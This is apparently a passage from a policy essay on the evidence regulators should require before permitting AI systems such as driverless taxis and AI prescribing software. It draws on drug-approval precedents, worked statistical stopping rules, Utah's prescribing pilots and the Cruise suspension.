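The central idea is to isolate the treatment's effect. A trial does this if patients have outcomes that could not have occurred during the study without an effective treatment. The EMA expects trials to meet this condition perfectly only in exceptional cases. It gives the example of spinal muscular atrophy, where doctors may be unsure which movements are impossible without treatment.

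Some AI systems could be shown to work without a control group. If someone who can't speak holds a conversation through software that turns brain signals into words, the software clearly works. A driverless taxi's safety benefit can't be shown this way, because human drivers also complete most trips without a crash. The benefit is a difference between two crash rates, so showing it requires a comparison with human drivers, however many safe trips the taxi makes.

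The EMA also wants the company to define success before the trial starts, for instance by setting a value that the end of the confidence interval must exceed. The agency is especially critical of companies that designate an exploratory trial as their main evidence after seeing the results. An operator that publishes a running safety record and applies for a permit when the figures look good is doing something similar. A city could address this by setting a limit now, such as requiring the 95% interval for the rate ratio to lie wholly below 0.8, and applying it to the fleet's next 50 million miles.

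The paper has been final since September 2024. The agency is still working on the related question of when a company may use a control group from outside its own trial. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that Europe lacks specific guidance on this, and schedules a draft for the last quarter of 2026 and adoption by mid-2027.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

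Britain's standard for automated vehicles, "careful and competent" driving, does not require trial results or a crash rate. The wording is close to the definition of careless driving in British law, so courts have long experience of applying such a test. But courts judge one driver in one incident, whereas a regulator has to judge a machine's behaviour in millions of situations.

The test sets how well a vehicle must drive but not how sure the regulator must be that it does, so one regulator might authorise a vehicle when 55% sure and another only when 95% sure. A demanding test partly makes up for this gap. If careful drivers have half as many crashes as average drivers, a vehicle meant to match careful drivers could have 50% more crashes than they do and still have a quarter fewer than average drivers.

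The test is still not in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Automated Vehicles Act in the second half of 2027.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that any institution relying on an AI system for an important decision should first write a Validity Case. In this document, it states the claim it is relying on, the evidence for the claim, what could undermine that evidence and why it applies to the people and place concerned. It also names who must answer a challenge and who can suspend the system. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

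| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword it or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or withhold permission |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend the use and review past decisions |

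They reject any universal accuracy threshold. The assessor has to justify how much evidence is enough, considering how severe the errors would be, who would suffer them, whether anyone could reverse them and what the alternatives are. They also warn against averaging, because strong evidence on one point can conceal a serious weakness on another. Suppose a city is 95% sure that a taxi fleet reduced injuries in Phoenix and, if so, 60% sure that it would do the same on icy streets. The average is 77.5%, but the probability that both claims are true is only 57%.

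The proposal dates from October 2026, and its effectiveness is untested. Using it for physical injuries would extend it beyond its original purpose. The procedure would transfer easily, but an assessor judging a taxi fleet would also need the decision rule, or something like it, to decide when there is enough evidence.

### Proposed standards

The table combines these precedents with the reasons sponsors give for not running a trial. Rows marked "New" go beyond any existing rule. The precedents in the other rows come from medicine, so applying them to AI systems is also a proposal.

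| Why there was no trial | Can anyone reverse the deployment? | Who bears the risk? | Minimum evidence | Who must supply it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial was possible, but nobody ran one | Either | Anyone | The trial, or a convincing reason for another design | Sponsor | European drug law |
| The benefit seemed evident | Yes | Users who chose the system | Outcomes that could not have occurred without it, judged by a criterion set in advance | Sponsor | EMA guidance on single-arm trials |
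| Too few people to study | Either | Users who chose the system | A known cause that the system corrects, a known course without it, and better outcomes in the people treated | Sponsor | FDA plausible mechanism draft |
| A trial would mean exposing people to a lethal agent | Either | Patients in an emergency | Success in animals under the Animal Rule, plus human safety data | Sponsor, which must study patients later if it can | Animal Rule |
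| The harm is too rare | Yes | Users and bystanders | A comparison of commoner injuries that shows a clear benefit for each group | Sponsor provides the data; someone independent analyses them | New, though the British draft principles also protect each group |
| The harm is too rare | No | Users and bystanders | Enough to pass the higher threshold for irreversible decisions, including results from a contained release | Sponsor, with tests by people it doesn't control | New |
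| The system was too dangerous to try on volunteers | Either | Anyone | No substitute is enough until the sponsor has reduced the danger | Sponsor | New |

Driverless taxis belong in the fifth row. Suppose a city requires the 95% interval for each group's rate ratio to lie entirely below 0.8. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, Waymo's injury-crash counts give upper limits of about 0.16 for pedestrians, 0.26 for cyclists and 0.37 for motorcyclists, so all three groups meet the requirement. The city would still need an independent analyst to repeat Waymo's analysis for each group, which should be possible with the crash list and mileage Waymo publishes.

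## Permitting a deployment on conditions

A decision-maker who finds the evidence strong enough will still sometimes be wrong. A conditional permit restricts the deployment's scale or duration and lapses unless further evidence arrives. These conditions limit how many people are hurt if the decision was wrong, and they can produce some of the missing evidence.

### What to write into the permit

Suppose a city of 12 districts decides to admit a driverless-taxi company. Its permit might read:

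> 1. The operator may run up to 500 cars in six districts, which the city picks by lot. The other six stay without driverless taxis until the permit ends.
> 2. The city will count serious crashes and all injury crashes, with separate totals for pedestrians and cyclists.
> 3. The attached table sets the number of crashes at which the fleet may grow, must pause or must stop.
> 4. A university team, chosen by the city and paid from the permit fee, receives all crash reports, video and mileage every month and publishes its results.
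> 5. A major software release goes first to part of the fleet and gets its own assessment.
> 6. The permit ends after two years. The city may renew it only after the team has reported.

The operator will probably object most to keeping the taxis out of six districts, whose residents may want them too. If the taxis are as safe as the operator believes, those residents lose two years of benefit. The city can justify the restriction only while independent experts still disagree about the safety claim, so it should let the team recommend allowing taxis into those districts early.

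The city has to fix the outcomes and limits before the first ride, just as researchers set a trial's stopping rule before it starts. The expiry date matters because officials rarely withdraw a service people have started using. With one, the service ends if nobody acts, so the operator has a reason to help the study finish.

### A worked stopping rule

Suppose human drivers in these districts average 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, so that 20 million miles would bring 4. Even a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers will sometimes have more than that by chance. If crashes happen independently, the probability of nine or more is:

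P(N ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ e⁻⁴ 4ᵏ/k! ≈ 0.02

The city could therefore suspend the fleet at its ninth serious crash. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 2% chance of being suspended under this rule. The city doesn't need to wait for the full 20 million miles, because the crash count can't go back down.

The rule is much worse at catching a dangerous fleet. If the true rate were double the human rate, 20 million miles would bring 8 crashes on average, and the fleet would reach nine only about 41% of the time. More often than not, the city would let it carry on. A longer stage does better:

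| Distance | Crashes expected at the human rate | Suspend at | Chance of suspending a fleet as safe as humans | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million miles | 4 | 9 | 2% | 41% |
| 40 million miles | 8 | 15 | 2% | 63% |
| 60 million miles | 12 | 20 | 2% | 82% |

The draft permit lasts two years because 500 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would cover 60 million miles in that time. But people get hurt while the city waits. A fleet with twice the human rate of serious crashes would typically have its twentieth after 50 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 10.

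The city should therefore judge an early stage mainly on injury crashes of any severity, which are more common than serious ones. If human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's published benchmark, they would average 12 over 3 million miles. The last row of the table then applies to 3 million miles instead of 60 million, and the fleet could cover that distance in about five weeks. This works only if a fleet that causes more serious injuries also causes more injuries overall, so the city should keep counting serious crashes through the later stages.

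Getting through a stage without an alarm is weak evidence of safety. A fleet as safe as human drivers would do so 98% of the time, but one twice as dangerous would do so 59% of the time. If those were the only possibilities and the city began 75% sure that the fleet was the safer kind, it should end up only 83% sure. Expansion needs a stricter test than survival, and a temporary pause can have a lower trigger than a suspension because it costs less:

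| Serious crashes in 20 million miles | City's response | If the fleet has a fifth of the human rate | If it has the human rate | If it has double the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Let the fleet grow | 81% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 to 5 | Keep it at its present size | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| 6 to 8 | Pause and investigate | Under 0.1% | 19% | 40% |
| 9 or more | Suspend | Almost never | 2% | 41% |

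With the pause included, the city would catch a doubled rate 81% of the time. It would also interrupt about one in five fleets that are only as safe as human drivers, which seems acceptable if the investigation takes a few weeks.

If the city restarts the count every 20 million miles, each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Over ten stages, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 20% chance of being wrongly suspended, so a long-running permit needs limits that cover its whole term.

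### Testing a new release against the old one

Koopman advises restarting the mileage count with each new software release, which leaves a city with no safety record for that release. But the operator already has a good comparison group in the cars running the old release. It could assign cars at random to either release for a few weeks, which is fair unless experts already know which one is safer.

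Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so we would expect 12 in 18 million miles. If we treat that rate as exactly known, the limit of 20 crashes would again detect a doubling of the rate 82% of the time. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so half of it would need nine weeks to cover that distance. That is slow for a company that updates often, and a release that doubled the injury crash rate would still be far below the human benchmark. A city might reasonably let routine updates spread during the comparison and hold back only a rebuilt driving system. It should also exempt urgent repairs, such as a fix for cars that pass stopped school buses.

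### What happened to drugs approved on conditions

Drug regulation has the longest record of conditional permission. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after patients asked for more flexibility. As *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* explains, the agency can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate outcome that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials.

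The FDA gave 46 cancer drugs accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) reports that 29 of them (63%) later received regular approval, but only 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. At least nine therefore received regular approval without showing a benefit. A benefit here means longer survival or better quality of life, according to Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024).

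Drugs with accelerated approval could pass their confirmatory trials because those trials often measured surrogates too. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 of these drugs and found that, for 23 of them, every confirmatory trial had a surrogate as its main outcome. A city could make the same mistake by admitting driverless taxis because they passed a driving test, then renewing their permit because they passed another.

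AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) also reports that companies or the agency had withdrawn 22% of the 46 drugs, while 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. A wider study, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, covers 90 uses of cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30, while the other 33 had no answer yet.

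These figures don't prove that accelerated approval did more harm than good. Some patients with fatal cancers got an effective drug years sooner, and some of the drugs in the unanswered cases may prove effective. The average time from approval to withdrawal also fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period AACR describes. But patients who took an ineffective drug before it was withdrawn had its side effects and perhaps missed a better treatment.

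The FDA gave companies a median of 49 months to complete the promised trials, according to the Medicare spending study, but many were still unfinished at the end of 2020. Of the 16 drugs without regular approval by then, nine had unfinished trials and three had trials that ended without reported results. Among 102 drug uses that received regular approval, those with the largest benefits tended to get it soonest, and the study of approval times concludes that patients and doctors should be wary of a drug whose trial is late.

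In late 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. A city could likewise refuse to let the first taxi carry passengers until its evaluator has a signed contract and a working supply of data.

### Keeping the comparison group

A comparison group can disappear even if everyone follows the permit, because people in the six excluded districts will cross a boundary to hail a driverless taxi, and some will move house or change jobs. If they use the taxis half as much as people in the other districts, the difference between the groups is halved and the study needs about four times as many people to detect the same benefit.

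Comparing the fleet with the city's remaining human drivers can also mislead. As driverless taxis spread, the people who still drive may be unusually careful or reckless, and the taxis may affect how often they crash. The city could instead use crash rates from before the launch, but ordinary cars will also improve after the launch. It is safer to record both benchmarks from the beginning and check whether they give the same answer.

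The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, has carried out early value assessments since 2022. Its committees assess promising technologies that have little evidence behind them, and may recommend temporary use while hospitals collect specified data. In 2025 NICE recommended four AI tools on these terms to help urgent care staff find fractures on X-rays.

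NICE had been stricter in 2023 about software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. It wanted more research before hospitals adopted the software, but said those already using it could continue if they evaluated it and a clinician also reviewed the images. This practical compromise avoided disrupting care, but it meant that the hospitals with the most experience of the software could no longer easily provide a comparison without it.

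### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. The national authority must approve a plan, and the test may last up to six months, which can be extended by another six. Article 61 requires informed consent from participants, who may withdraw at any time. Someone must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

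These conditions suit software that ranks job applicants, because an employer can ignore the ranking. They don't suit driverless taxis well, because nobody can reverse a collision or get consent from every pedestrian, and a year is a short time for counting rare injuries.

The EU has since amended the Act, effective July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says real-world testing should also be possible for high-risk systems covered by further product laws, including those on cars and aircraft. The obligations now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

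Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a stand-alone system already on the market in December 2027 will face the new obligations only if its provider later modifies it substantially. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. For other systems, the rule works in the opposite way to an expiry date, because a company that enters the market early and makes no substantial changes can avoid the obligations indefinitely.

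### Phasing clinical AI like drug trials

Drug companies test a new drug in a few people before they test it in thousands. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe a proposal by Jacqueline You and four colleagues to introduce AI into hospitals in a similar way:

- in phase 1, the hospital runs the system on old records or silently on current ones;
- in phase 2, the system works on live data, usually in the background, while staff set limits for its performance;
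- in phase 3, several clinics use it and compare the results with usual care;
- in phase 4, the hospital monitors it for declining accuracy and unfair results, and updates or removes it if necessary.

This plan could be adopted by a hospital without waiting for a regulator, and would have caught the failure in the Toronto kidney model before any child was at risk. But phase 3 of a drug's development usually includes a randomised trial, while this plan requires only a comparison. One example compares AI-drafted notes with clinicians' own and measures staff burnout, but not patients' health. The plan also moves from a system that mostly runs in the background to one that several clinics use. A small stage in between, in which the system acts and a doctor checks every decision, would make that step less abrupt.

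### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried such a stage. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a licensing agency can together relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. One agreement covers Nolla Health, whose software prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) and the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe how physicians' review becomes less strict.

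| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the software then returns to full review. Outside auditors check its records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*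 (2026). The article also quotes the law professor Sara Gerke asking whether the software needs the FDA's permission, which a state can't waive.

This is close to the draft taxi permit, except that it has no comparison group. Agreement with physicians is a surrogate measure, and it can't show whether patients' skin improves more than it would have with an ordinary appointment or a cream from a pharmacy. The target is also low, since Nolla reported before the launch that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations. And even if none of the 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. A sample of 500 may be enough for acne creams, whose risks doctors know well, but it would be far too small for heart drugs.

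Utah's earlier agreement, with the company Doctronic, does include drugs for serious conditions. The company's software renews existing prescriptions from a list that originally contained 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. At first, Doctronic could apply to leave the fully supervised phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs. It has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which increased deaths among heart patients in the CAST trial.

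In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board worried mainly that the software would later act without such approval. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

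Checking a random 10% sample can reveal a common fault fairly quickly, but patients may encounter a rare one before the sample includes it. Suppose software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a dangerous error. The chance that the sample includes none of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over three months, the chance of missing all 15 is still 21%.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. It could have started measuring benefit sooner, without loosening anyone's supervision, by comparing how often Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere ran out of medicine.

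### Missing miles and the suspension of Cruise

A stopping rule has to take into account the number of miles driven, because nine crashes would be a reason to stop a deployment after 20 million miles but not after 200 million. Since 2021 NHTSA has required driverless-car companies to report crashes. IIHS complains that they don't have to report their mileage or whether a human driver was supervising. Its researchers found 50 crashes involving Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, that a person would probably have reported to the police, but couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate.

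Federal data also arrive too slowly for a stopping rule. The IIHS analysis appeared almost 19 months after the last crashes it covered, and Waymo's cars drove more than 200 million miles in that time. The institute's president thinks the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, also wants officials to have the information they need to monitor the cars (*New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*, GHSA, 2026). A city can require monthly mileage reports as a condition of its permit without waiting for federal law to change.

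Adkins's warning against overreacting to a single incident is sensible for most crashes, but not for the one involving Cruise in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise taxi. Zipper recounts that the taxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to operate without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company had not initially shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. State regulators later fined the company for not being fully truthful, and its owner, General Motors, closed it in December 2024.

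The crash exposed a fault that other cars in the fleet could share, although it would hardly have changed a count of crashes. The regulator also had reason to doubt everything else the company had reported. A permit should therefore list events that suspend the fleet regardless of the number of crashes, such as a car driving on with a person trapped beneath it or an operator withholding a recording. The evaluator should get the video directly from the cars' records instead of waiting for the operator to select it.

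Smaller gaps can also weaken a stopping rule. Suppose a fleet has double the human rate of serious crashes, but a quarter of those crashes are not counted because nobody obtained the police report. The average count over 20 million miles falls from 8 to 6, and the chance of reaching nine drops from 41% to 15%. The city can prevent this by counting every crash of unknown severity as serious until the operator supplies the missing report.
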